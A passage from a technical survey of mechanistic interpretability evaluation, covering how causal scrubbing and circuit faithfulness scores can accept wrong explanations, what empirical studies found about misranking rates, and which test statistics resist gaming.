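Scrubbing can also improve a network's performance by making its errors less correlated, as with the two matching errors of +1 or −1 that partly canceled once they came from different inputs. Someone can use this improvement to offset the performance lost when a hypothesis leaves out a mechanism.

Chan and colleagues show how the improvement arises in a network that has to represent two features with a single neuron. The task is to compute ax1² + bx2², and the network outputs (cx1 + dx2)² + e. Expanding the square gives

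c²x1² + d²x2² + 2cd·x1x2 + e

The first two terms are useful. The third is interference, an error that the network makes because the features share a neuron.

For example, suppose a, b, c and d are 1 and e is 0. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each taking the value 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 1/4. The correct answer is x1² + x2², and the network's error is 2x1x2. The error is 2 or −2 on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so the average squared error is 1. Shuffling the labels raises this average to 2.

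A reasonable hypothesis is that x1² and x2² matter and that the interference term, 2x1x2, is just noise. Scrubbing then takes the interference from a random input, which leaves the average loss at 1. If a researcher instead rewrites 2x1x2 as x1x2 + x1x2 and draws the two halves from different inputs, the halves sometimes cancel, and the interference adds only 0.5 to the loss. The normal algorithm would take both halves from the same input, but the researcher can write them as separate nodes under the rules.

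That lowers the loss by 0.5, which is just enough to hide a serious mistake. If the hypothesis also treats x2² as unimportant, scrubbing takes this term from a random input too, which gives the wrong value half the time and adds 0.5 to the loss.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1² and x2² matter, interference in one piece | 1 | 100% |
| x1² and x2² matter, interference in two pieces | 0.5 | 150% |
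| Only x1² matters, interference in one piece | 1.5 | 50% |
| Only x1² matters, interference in two pieces | 1 | 100% |

The last hypothesis gets the same score as the first, even though it leaves out half of what the network does. An adversary can also choose how much to hide. With k equal pieces, the interference adds only 1/k to the loss, so more pieces allow larger omissions.

Researchers can do this by accident. For example, dividing the information at each position raised the parenthesis checker's score by seven points. If the score had started at 93%, a similar rise would have brought it close to 100% and might have looked like a success.

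### Leaving out inhibition

A network may use a rule of thumb that isn't always right and have other components that counteract it. The negative heads in the IOI task do this by lowering the score of a name that other heads copy. This can help in ordinary text, where copying a name is sometimes a mistake, but it only does harm in the IOI prompts, where copying the right name is always correct.

Redwood Research points out that a hypothesis that ignores inhibitory components will overestimate how much the rule of thumb they work against contributes. The overestimate can then make up for other helpful components that the hypothesis also ignores. In the example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the logit of the correct word, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. Suppose a researcher claims that only the induction head matters. If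 the other contributions are close to 0 on the inputs that scrubbing draws, the scrubbed logit is also about 10, and the researcher concludes that the induction head accounts for the whole logit. If the hypothesis had included the inhibitory head, the scrubbed logit would have been about 7, and the researcher would have noticed the missing 3.

Chan and colleagues expect this problem to be rare, because the effects of the omitted helpful and harmful components have to cancel exactly. They also don't expect it when the tester measures loss on data like the network's training data, since training would tend to remove components that only do harm. Both reasons are weaker if somebody is choosing the hypothesis or the data. Chan and colleagues mention that a researcher could keep adding helpful components to the hypothesis and stop when the score reaches 100%, which would leave out helpful and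 harmful components whose effects cancel.

An automated search makes the coincidence even more likely. Twenty optional components have 2^20, or about a million, subsets, and one wrong subset with the right total is enough. A tester can also create the problem by testing only on inputs where the rule of thumb works, because inhibition that is useful elsewhere only hurts performance on those inputs. The induction experiment partly did this, because its texts favored induction, though inhibition could still be useful on some of them.

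### Features that occur together

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together, like x1 and x2 above. Redwood Research says that a high but imperfect correlation causes a milder version of the same problem, and calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct.

The loss a false hypothesis recovers can depend on how often the feature it names agrees with the real one. Suppose a component detects feature A, but the hypothesis is that it detects feature B. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and the two agree on a fraction r of inputs. The network is always right when the component holds the correct value of A, and always wrong when it doesn't. Scrubbing replaces the component's activation with one from an input that has the same value of B. The chance that this input also has the same value of A is r² + (1 − r)². Shuffling the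 labels makes the network wrong half of the time, so the loss recovered, measured by the error rate, is (2r − 1)².

| Inputs on which A and B agree | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 64% |

At 95% agreement, using the wrong feature lowers the score by nearly a fifth. A tester might notice that drop if the explanation were otherwise perfect, but real explanations usually have other gaps that also lower the score. This makes the wrong feature hard to spot, as with the first account of the parenthesis checker.

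Choosing a dataset in which features A and B coincide is enough to let a false hypothesis pass, without any change to the hypothesis. Adding inputs on which A and B differ lets the test separate them, just as recoloring the digits separated size from color.

### Claims too vague to fail

Some hypotheses pass because they specify very little. One example, from the same source as the XOR example, is a graph that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. The hypothesis that it checks whether x0 is greater than x1 had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 0.49 with random labels.

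On the dataset, the hypothesis correctly describes which outputs go with which inputs, and it is wrong only if someone takes it to mean that the graph compares the two numbers directly. Outside the dataset, the description can give the wrong output. With x0 = −2 and x1 = 3, for example, 1/x0 is less than 1/x1 but x0 is not greater than x1.

The usual advice, to make the hypothesis more specific, wouldn't help here. A researcher could add separate nodes for x0 and x1 and claim that the components computing 1/x0 and 1/x1 carry x0 and x1 themselves. But two inputs have the same x0 exactly when they have the same 1/x0, so both accounts permit the same swaps and the loss would still be 0. The advice works for mergesort and quicksort because their intermediate results group the inputs differently.

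Because researchers may rewrite the network's graph, even emptier hypotheses can pass. The graph includes the loss calculation, so if a network gets a loss of 0 on every input in the dataset, a researcher may replace the whole calculation with a function that always returns 0, which explains nothing about the network. The developers accept that such rewrites are possible. They intended the method to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not to guarantee that it describes a mechanism.

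Chan and colleagues say they don't know how to reward specific explanations. They tentatively suggest giving each hypothesis a budget for how much it can reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. A hypothesis with one node for the whole network would use up a lot of this budget, because it requires every component to run on the same input. A detailed hypothesis would use less, because it lets different components run on different inputs.

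### Explanations that later evidence can overturn

Redwood Research regards explanations of networks as defeasible reasoning. Unlike a valid mathematical proof, a good argument of this kind can lose its force when someone adds a further fact. Redwood therefore doesn't regard the failures from inhibition and from separately drawn errors as faults of causal scrubbing in particular.

Both examples fit this description. Adding the inhibitory head to the induction hypothesis lowers the logit from 10 to 7. In the other example, adding the fact that the two halves of the interference are always equal raises the last hypothesis's loss from 1 to 1.5. In each case, the original score was correct for an incomplete hypothesis, and adding one true statement revealed that something was missing. The developers hope to find such additions systematically by letting an opponent search for them.

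Chan and colleagues had considered using causal scrubbing as a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. They concluded that it can't play this role, and they guess that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. Researchers who publish their hypotheses and expect others to criticize them can reasonably accept this limitation. It is a bigger problem for the automated searches that Chan and colleagues also hoped to run, because a search that stops at the first high-scoring hypothesis won't look for the fact that would overturn it.

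Chan and colleagues report that they were sometimes confused about which of two reasonable hypotheses was right, and that exaggerated counterexamples helped them decide. One commenter on Redwood Research's article asked how often well-meaning people would find false positives, which examples built by hand can't show.

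## How often wrong explanations win

To measure how often wrong explanations pass, researchers need a way to tell which explanations are wrong, a set of candidates to test, and a rule for what counts as passing. Existing studies differ widely on all three, so their percentages can't be averaged.

### Edited circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues measured how often a faithfulness score misranks two circuits of equal size. Their main score is

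F(S) = −(average over validation prompts of KL(M ‖ S))

Here M stands for the probabilities that the intact model gives to the possible answers, and S for the probabilities after the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. The KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, so the best possible score is 0. The researchers computed F on 100 prompts and then used 100 others to decide which circuit was really better:

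Q(S) = average over test prompts of (answers that match the intact model's ÷ answers scored)

On the Greater-Than task, where the model completes a span of years, Q instead counts answers later than the starting year. Q always uses resampling ablation, whichever ablation the researchers used for F. The replacement values come from three other prompts in turn.

F and Q can rank two circuits differently even on the same prompts. Suppose the intact model always gives the right name a probability of 60% and the wrong name 40%. Circuit W gives them 49% and 51%, so its top answer never matches the model's and its Q is 0%. Circuit B gives them 95% and 5%, so its Q is 100%. But W's probabilities are closer to the model's, so its F is −0.02 while B's is −0.56. Ranking W above B counts as a misranking here, although someone who cares more about probabilities than answers might reasonably prefer W.

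The candidates came from published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym). Another ten tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that other researchers built to perform known computations. Geng and colleagues made up to 180 variants of each circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them. They then compared every pair of variants for the same task.

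| Task | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench, lowest to highest | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than with zero ablation, choosing between circuits by the score would have picked the worse one more than half the time. But this column mixes two kinds of disagreement. Some circuits work when the rest of the network outputs zeros and fail when it outputs resampled values, and Miller and colleagues would say these are circuits for different tasks. The resampling column is the fairer test because F and Q use the same ablation there.

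Most of the errors under resampling were small. On the four language-model tasks, the median misranked pair differed by one percentage point in Q. On three of those tasks, one point is three answers out of 300, so some of the errors probably come from chance differences between the two sets of prompts. If we count only misranked pairs that differ by at least five points, the pooled rate for the four tasks falls from 5.7% to 0.7% of pairs. The same cutoff lowers it from 15.5% to 5.9% under mean ablation and from 32.1% to 21.0% under zero ablation, so the choice of ablation matters more for large errors than for small ones.

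The misranking rate also depends on how similar the paired circuits are. IOI circuits with one changed connection matched the model on 99% of answers on average, and those with 75% of their connections changed matched it on 48%. Even an inaccurate score can separate those two groups. Under resampling, the misranking rate was 15.2% when both circuits in a pair had the same number of changes and 4.4% when the numbers differed. The overall rate of 6.1% combines both kinds of pair, so a different mix of edits would have changed it.

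### Known mechanisms and the yardstick

For InterpBench, the researchers could also compare edited circuits with one that carries out the known computation. F misranked 2.8% of these pairs under resampling, 4.7% under mean ablation and 30.5% under zero ablation. In one task with zero ablation, all 30 circuits with 75% of their connections replaced scored higher than the known circuit, even though they matched the model on only 11% of answers on average, compared with 99.9% for the known circuit.

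These are the clearest cases of a wrong mechanism beating a right one, but even here the edits don't always make the mechanism wrong. In another InterpBench task, the listed mechanism has 30 connections, but the circuit in the experiment has 587. Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component involved, because dropping some of them changed the circuit's outputs. A connection removed at random from the 587 will usually be one of the extra ones, so the listed mechanism may still be complete.

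Q is the only measure available for the pretrained models, although it measures only behavior, and a circuit can score higher on it than a better description of the mechanism. The published Docstring circuit matches the model on only 34% of answers under resampling, and the circuits that two of the automated search methods found match it on 36% and 37% on average. These circuits may be better than the published one, but a difference of two or three points between circuits that all fail on most prompts is poor evidence about which one the model uses.

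A supporter of the method could reply that mechanisms and behavior aren't independent. Replacing more of a known circuit usually lowered Q, from almost 100% to around 10% on most InterpBench tasks, so a large difference in Q is fairly good evidence that one circuit has lost something important. This argument doesn't help much with most of the misrankings under resampling, where Q differed by only a point or two.

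### Circuits found by search

Researchers seldom have to choose between random edits of a published circuit. More often they run a search algorithm and have to choose between its results. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four such algorithms:

- ACDC goes through the connections and removes those whose removal changes the output very little.
- EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.
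- EAP-IG does the same but averages the gradients over several steps between two settings.
- Edge-SP learns by training which connections to keep.

The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times per task with different prompts, selected circuits of the same size as the published one, and compared each circuit only with others from the same algorithm. Under resampling, the misranking rates on the four language-model tasks were 20.6% for ACDC, 15.9% for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG and 13.2% for Edge-SP. On InterpBench, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

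Pooled over the four algorithms, the misranking rate for language models is 18.0%, about three times the rate for edited circuits. Misrankings that lost five points or more were as rare as before, at 0.7% of pairs, so the higher rate does not show that search makes the score much less reliable. The search algorithms mostly returned circuits of similar quality, so they are harder to rank, and ranking them wrongly matters less.

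Ties also distort the comparison between the language-model tasks and InterpBench. Geng and colleagues include pairs with equal Q in the total, although such pairs can't be misranked. About 38% of the InterpBench pairs were ties, compared with 15% on the language-model tasks, because many InterpBench circuits matched the model almost perfectly. Excluding ties raises the pooled misranking rate under resampling from 8.7% to about 14% on InterpBench, and from 18.0% to about 21% on the language-model tasks.

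Changing the formula for the score didn't remove the errors. The researchers tried two others, the logit difference and the corresponding difference in probabilities, and found error rates of 16.4% and 17.6% on the same language-model pairs. Sometimes all three formulas favored the worse circuit. Their agreement is therefore only modest evidence that the favored circuit is better, particularly since the scores are all computed from the same ablated runs.

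### Putting signals back

Geng and colleagues think the ablation itself causes many of the errors. When a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit, the components inside it still run, but on inputs they might never receive in the intact model. Two circuits can react differently to those inputs, and the one that is less disrupted gets the higher score. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

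To test the idea, they picked 100 pairs of circuits from the search results that differed by at least half a point in Q and that F had misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. For each pair they tried up to 50 sets of connections, starting with about 80% of the available groups and eventually going down to 5%.

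In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the order on both the validation and test prompts. These included 49 of the 50 pairs that F had misranked under resampling, so using real activations from other prompts doesn't avoid the problem. In 60 pairs, a restoration at the 5% level was enough to reverse the order. The median successful restoration at that level covered one receiving component and 17 connections.

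This shows that the ranking can depend on a few signals from outside the circuits, but it is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original mistake. Each pair has only two possible orders, so we would expect 50 attempts to reverse many close pairs, whatever caused the error. Checking the reversal on new prompts guards against a fluke of the validation prompts, but it doesn't address this problem. Geng and colleagues didn't compare their restorations with random changes of the same size. Running the same search on 100 correctly ranked pairs would also help. If it reversed 96 of those too, we would learn that rankings are fragile, but very little about why some of them are wrong.

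The researchers had to know which circuit was correct to tell which restoration worked, so the 96% also doesn't show how often a better test would fix wrong results. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit can't compute itself.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses networks so small that a program can list almost all candidate explanations instead of sampling them. One network computes XOR with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them gave the right output on every input.

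They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. An assignment passed if each neuron's activations separated cleanly into the 0s and 1s that its gate should produce. Circuits had about 536 passing assignments each on average, and 45,543 in total. This shows that checking whether activations fit an interpretation, without swapping any activations, is a weak test.

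The other half of the study did use interchange interventions. The researchers started from algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate variables, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Even with only two algorithms, they found 159 places in the network where one or the other met this requirement.

Two binary inputs have four possible settings, which give 16 combinations of base and source. The researchers could test all 16, so more swaps of the same variable would not have ruled out any more explanations. Swapping several variables at once might have, because they define IIA for swaps of one variable at a time.

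As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of passing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for interpretations of circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for placements of algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one passing placement, and none had exactly one passing interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left the network with less unused capacity.

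If only one explanation can be right, at least 3,699 of the 3,700 passing placements must be wrong. But many of these explanations are very similar. For one XOR network, 4 of 56 algorithms passed, and the paper lists all four. The first is "at least one input is 1, and not both". The second is "not (both are 1 or neither is)". These two use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each intermediate result they call 0 and which 1. The other two compute the same intermediate results and add a redundant check. I hesitate to call these four algorithms rival explanations, though they also differ in which neuron they assign to each step.

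The networks are also far smaller than any language model. To address this, the researchers tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, then much narrower ones. They could search only the narrow last part, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. If the first part contains any valid circuit, that circuit can be combined with each of the 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many valid circuits. This result covers one network and doesn't show how often the same happens in others.

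### Groups of neurons in pretrained models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of a small group of candidate neurons in pretrained language models. Twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, so a researcher can intervene on all of them.

The work follows a demonstration in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a large language model. The model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz studied other neurons, in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, to find out what such a result establishes about the neurons removed.

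In the first experiment, a model chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing these neurons lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the group had similar effects on reworded questions. Zeroing a group chosen on the first ten questions also lowered the preference by 24% on ten new ones.

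The wrong hypothesis, that these neurons carry the answer, passed the comparison with random neurons, the additivity check and the transfer check. It failed only under resampling: when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same values on every question. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needs for this kind of question, and there was no sign that it removed anything about Paris in particular.

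The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here "Simba". Patching random neurons never had this effect.

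Fewer than 12 neurons would have been enough in all 28 cases. One neuron was enough in eight cases, and no case needed more than eight neurons. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preference. Two researchers could therefore name entirely different neurons as the cause, and both explanations would pass the same patching test. Such disjoint subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had a strong one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after looking at some of the results, so the difference between the two groups needs a new test.

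In another control, activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer (a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model), so part of the patching effect comes from disrupting the computation rather than inserting "Simba". The experiments were small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. The 17 of 28 figure measures how often a successful patch fails to identify a unique set of neurons. It isn't a false acceptance rate, because two different subsets can both contribute to the real mechanism.

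### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Researchers who count passing explanations treat two circuits as rivals if they contain different parts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether this is justified. They used a copying task in which a model sees words in the order A B C D, then some others, then A B C, and should continue with D. Except in one mixed condition, all the words in a sequence came from one of four frequency bands, meaning that they were about equally common in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits with ACDC by running each of the five conditions three times on each of five Pythia models.

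The circuits for different word-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable. These results suggest that the models copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, though someone who compared only the circuits' structure might have concluded that the mechanisms differ.

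The differences probably come from the way ACDC searches. Suppose two connections carry the same information, as in an OR circuit. Removing either is harmless while the other remains, so the algorithm deletes one and then must keep the other. Small differences in the data can decide which one it keeps. Repeated runs on words from a single band also gave different circuits, which fits this explanation.

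A negative result like this could just mean that the tests can't detect different mechanisms. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt when given one cue and answering from a memorized table when given the other. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same circuit analysis detected the difference. On the original task, the analysis could still miss a band-specific advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy. It also couldn't detect differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

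Thousands of passing circuits don't necessarily mean thousands of wrong explanations, because many may be incomplete descriptions of one redundant mechanism. Such a description is still wrong if a researcher claims that its connections are the only ones that matter. This objection applies less to the results of Geng and colleagues, who count a pair of circuits as misranked only if the two differ in how often they match the model.

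The study also found that a common way of testing circuits can let wrong claims about wiring pass. Suppose a circuit includes heads A, B, C and D, and the connection from A to B, but not those from A to C and D. Many researchers ablate only whole components outside the circuit, which leaves all three of A's connections working. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections. A circuit could therefore look nearly perfect even though most of its listed wiring is inadequate.

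### What the rates have in common

| Study | What counts as wrong | Where the candidates came from | What counts as passing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geng and colleagues, edited circuits | Lower Q than an equal-sized rival | Edits to published circuits | Higher F than the rival | 5.7% of language-model pairs under resampling |
| Geng and colleagues, searched circuits | Lower Q than an equal-sized rival | Four search algorithms | Higher F than the rival | 18.0% of language-model pairs under resampling |
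| *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* | Any algorithm or placement other than the true one | Near-complete lists for tiny networks | IIA of 100% | Over 98% of networks did not have exactly one passing placement |
| Yavuz | The claim that only one set of neurons can change the answer | All subsets of 12 selected neurons | Patching changes the preferred answer | 17 of 28 cases had separate sufficient subsets |
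| Khanzadeh and colleagues, networks with a bypass | A wrong prediction for some permitted intervention | 64 candidates, all false | Surviving elimination | Every certificate at radius 2 was wrong |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the tests from safe to unsafe, because their denominators count different things: pairs of circuits, whole networks, questions and runs of a procedure. All the candidates tested by elimination were false, and the 5.7% would look much worse if all the edited circuits had been nearly as good as the published ones.

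None of these studies measured how often a wrong explanation built to pass the tests would do so. The closest evidence comes from circuits found by search algorithms, and it varies widely between algorithms. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with random edits under resampling, F misranked 8 of 180 pairs. With circuits from EAP-IG, it misranked 23 of 30, and with circuits from each of the other three algorithms, it misranked none.

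Even a low rate of pairwise errors does little to stop a wrong explanation from winning when someone can keep the highest-scoring of many candidates. Under mean ablation, F misranked the published IOI circuit in 61 of 180 comparisons with edited circuits. Some edited circuits that matched the model less often than the published one still had a higher F, so anyone who scored all the circuits and kept the one with the highest F would have reported an edited circuit.

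Researchers could use InterpBench to measure directly how often wrong explanations win when optimized to do so. For each task, they would remove a necessary part of the known circuit, forbid the search algorithm from restoring it, and let the algorithm choose all the other connections to maximize F. The pass rate would be the share of tasks on which the resulting circuit scored at least as high as the known one.

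## Which test statistics are hardest to game

A wrong explanation passes more easily under some test statistics than others. If the statistic is the difference between two average losses, improvements on some inputs can cancel damage on others. Stricter statistics require the network's behavior to stay the same on every input, or require a circuit to keep behaving like the network after further components are removed from both.

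### Four statistics for one wrong hypothesis

The XOR network that outputs its first bit is a convenient test case because cancellation lets the claim that it outputs the second bit pass causal scrubbing. Scrubbing under that claim flips the output in half the runs. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | Result for a perfect explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
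| Difference between average losses | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute difference in loss per run | 1 in half of the runs, 0 in the others | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output agreement | same output in half of the runs | 50% | 100% |
| Largest difference in loss | 1 whenever the output flips | 1 | 0 |

Only the difference between averages accepts the wrong hypothesis.

The per-run statistic requires comparing each run's scrubbed loss with the intact loss before averaging. Suppose the intact loss on some input is 1, and the scrubbed loss is 0 in half of the runs and 2 in the other half. The difference is 0 if the tester averages the scrubbed losses first, but 1 if the tester compares each run with the intact loss first.

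Comparing losses also misses any change in output that doesn't affect the loss. If the intact model wrongly continues a sentence with "Tom" and the scrubbed model wrongly continues it with "shop", a loss that counts errors is the same for both. Comparing the outputs directly catches this difference. The usual measure for language models is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so changes on different inputs can't cancel out in the average. The average is zero only if the two models' outputs are identical on every input tested.

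The average and largest divergences are both zero only when the explanation's predictions match the network's behavior on every input tested. The two statistics can therefore lead to different verdicts only if the tester tolerates some error, as testers always do in practice. If the tester accepts 95% average agreement, an adversary's explanation can pass while being completely wrong on one input in twenty.

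One commenter in an online discussion of the XOR example proposed the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences in loss by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. The test wouldn't have helped, because the XOR network's differences are +1 and −1 equally often.

### Should a test penalize harmless noise?

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about divergence. One argued that testers should compare the scrubbed outputs with the intact outputs, not with the correct answers. Two networks can have the same average loss and still give very different outputs, so comparing only their losses discards most of the information.

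A defender of average loss replied that researchers sometimes want to explain an average. For example, a researcher may want to know why a model does well on a validation set, to predict whether it will do well on other data. Suppose the model's features interfere with each other and add random noise to its outputs. An explanation that leaves out the interference will mispredict many outputs, so it will score badly on divergence. But understanding the noise wouldn't help predict whether the main mechanism generalizes. The developers of causal scrubbing prefer average loss for a similar reason. They point out that a researcher who had to match every output would have to explain even the outputs of a randomly initialized network, which does nothing interesting.

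The critic wasn't convinced, arguing that if the interference changes the outputs, an explanation that omits it is incomplete and the score should reflect that. Otherwise people can make spurious claims and dismiss the mismatches as noise. A rule of thumb that makes no net difference on the test data may be crucial on other data, and leftover memorized answers that are harmless in one setting may ruin performance in another.

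When someone selects hypotheses for their scores, the critic has the better argument, since under average loss it costs nothing to call a mechanism noise. But comparing outputs doesn't solve the whole problem. The earlier network with the interference term, 2x1x2, is an example. The reasonable hypothesis treats only the interference as noise, and the false one hides the omission of x2² by splitting the interference into two halves. Both recover 100% of the loss, but the other statistics can be worked out from the same probabilities:

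| Statistic | Reasonable hypothesis | False hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between average losses | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute difference in loss per run | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| Average squared difference between outputs | 2 | 2 |
| Share of runs with identical outputs | 59% | 31% |
| Largest difference in loss | 4 | 9 |

The squared difference between outputs is 2 under both hypotheses. Under the reasonable hypothesis, the intact and the scrubbed interference each contribute 1. Under the false one, the intact interference contributes 1, the two scrubbed halves together contribute 0.5, and the randomized x2² contributes the other 0.5. Any tolerance that accepts the reasonable hypothesis will also accept the false one. Counting identical outputs separates the two, because a small mismatch counts as much as a large one. The largest difference also separates them, but a difference of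 9 occurs in only about one run in 170.

The choice between loss and divergence depends partly on the claim being tested. Average loss is a fair test of whether a mechanism accounts for the model's average performance, but a poor test of whether the mechanism is how the model computes its answers, which is what researchers usually want to claim.

### The worst input

Researchers usually report a circuit's faithfulness as an average over many prompts, which can hide large errors on individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the intact model. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the prompt, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the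 replacement prompt, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the worst IOI prompt, an ordinary sentence in which Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany, the model predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 14.64 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about one in two million.

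The worst cases can also show what a circuit lacks. Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs share one replacement prompt, which has a parameter called "file", and in most of them the circuit predicts "file" even though it isn't in the original prompt. Something outside the circuit therefore strongly influences the answer. For IOI, the researchers suspect components that become active when the sentence mentions a romantic object. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the worst of all involves a basketball, and the dataset has only eight objects. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, with the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst pairs.

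These pairs are a harder test than the one the circuits originally passed, in which an IOI replacement prompt had the same place and object as the original. The researchers defend the change by noting that the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't depend on places or objects. With the original pairing, the average divergence fell to 0.59 for IOI and 1.38 for Docstring. The worst pairs improved far less and were still about 15 and 10 standard deviations above those averages, with divergences of roughly 9 and 11.

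A maximum is an unstable test statistic because it depends on how many inputs the tester tries. If a circuit fails on one input in a thousand, a test with 100 inputs has about a 10% chance of finding a failure, and a test with 5,000 has a 99% chance. A maximum is also a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. A claim about a network with 0-or-1 answers gets the worst possible score of 1 whether it fails on a single input or on all of them.

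High percentiles are more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many samples they require. With 1,049 independent pairs, the sixth-largest divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 pairs. These guarantees cover only the population of prompts that the tester samples, so an adversary who chooses that population can leave out the inputs on which the circuit fails.

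### Removing parts of the circuit

A circuit can match the model on every input and still omit half of the mechanism. In the OR circuit, component A alone gives the right output on every input, so even a search for the worst input would not reveal that B is missing. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem when they identified the IOI circuit, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Their completeness criterion is that the circuit and the model should remain similar after losing the same components. For a circuit C, a model M and any subset K of the circuit's components,

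incompleteness(K) = |D(C without K) − D(M without K)|

Here D is the average logit difference. In the OR example, if C contains only A and we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit always outputs 0, while the model still gives the right output through B.

The IOI circuit has more than 20 heads and therefore over a million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole groups of heads with the same role, such as all the name movers. The incompleteness was small every time, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then ran a greedy search that built each subset one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. The search found subsets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. Most of these subsets mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers couldn't interpret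 them.

They ran the same tests on a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so ordinary faithfulness would rank the simpler circuit higher. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads exposed its weakness, because the model then did much better than the circuit. The greedy search, the strictest version of the test, found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so it rejected both but, unlike the milder versions, didn't show which was better.

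Completeness can also be gamed. A greedy search can miss the worst subset, so a researcher who searches carelessly is more likely to report a complete circuit. Because D is an average over prompts, a circuit could match the model while being too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others. The simplest way to pass is to include the whole network, which has an incompleteness of 0 for every K.

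To rule out oversized circuits, *Interpretability in the Wild* adds a minimality criterion. For each component v, the circuit must contain some subset K such that removing v along with K changes performance substantially compared with removing K alone. In the OR circuit, for example, removing A matters once B is gone. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, although the smallest effects were only about 1% of the model's logit difference. A more thorough search makes the minimality test easier to pass, because one favorable K is enough to justify keeping a component, whereas it makes the completeness test harder to pass.

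### Ranking against random circuits

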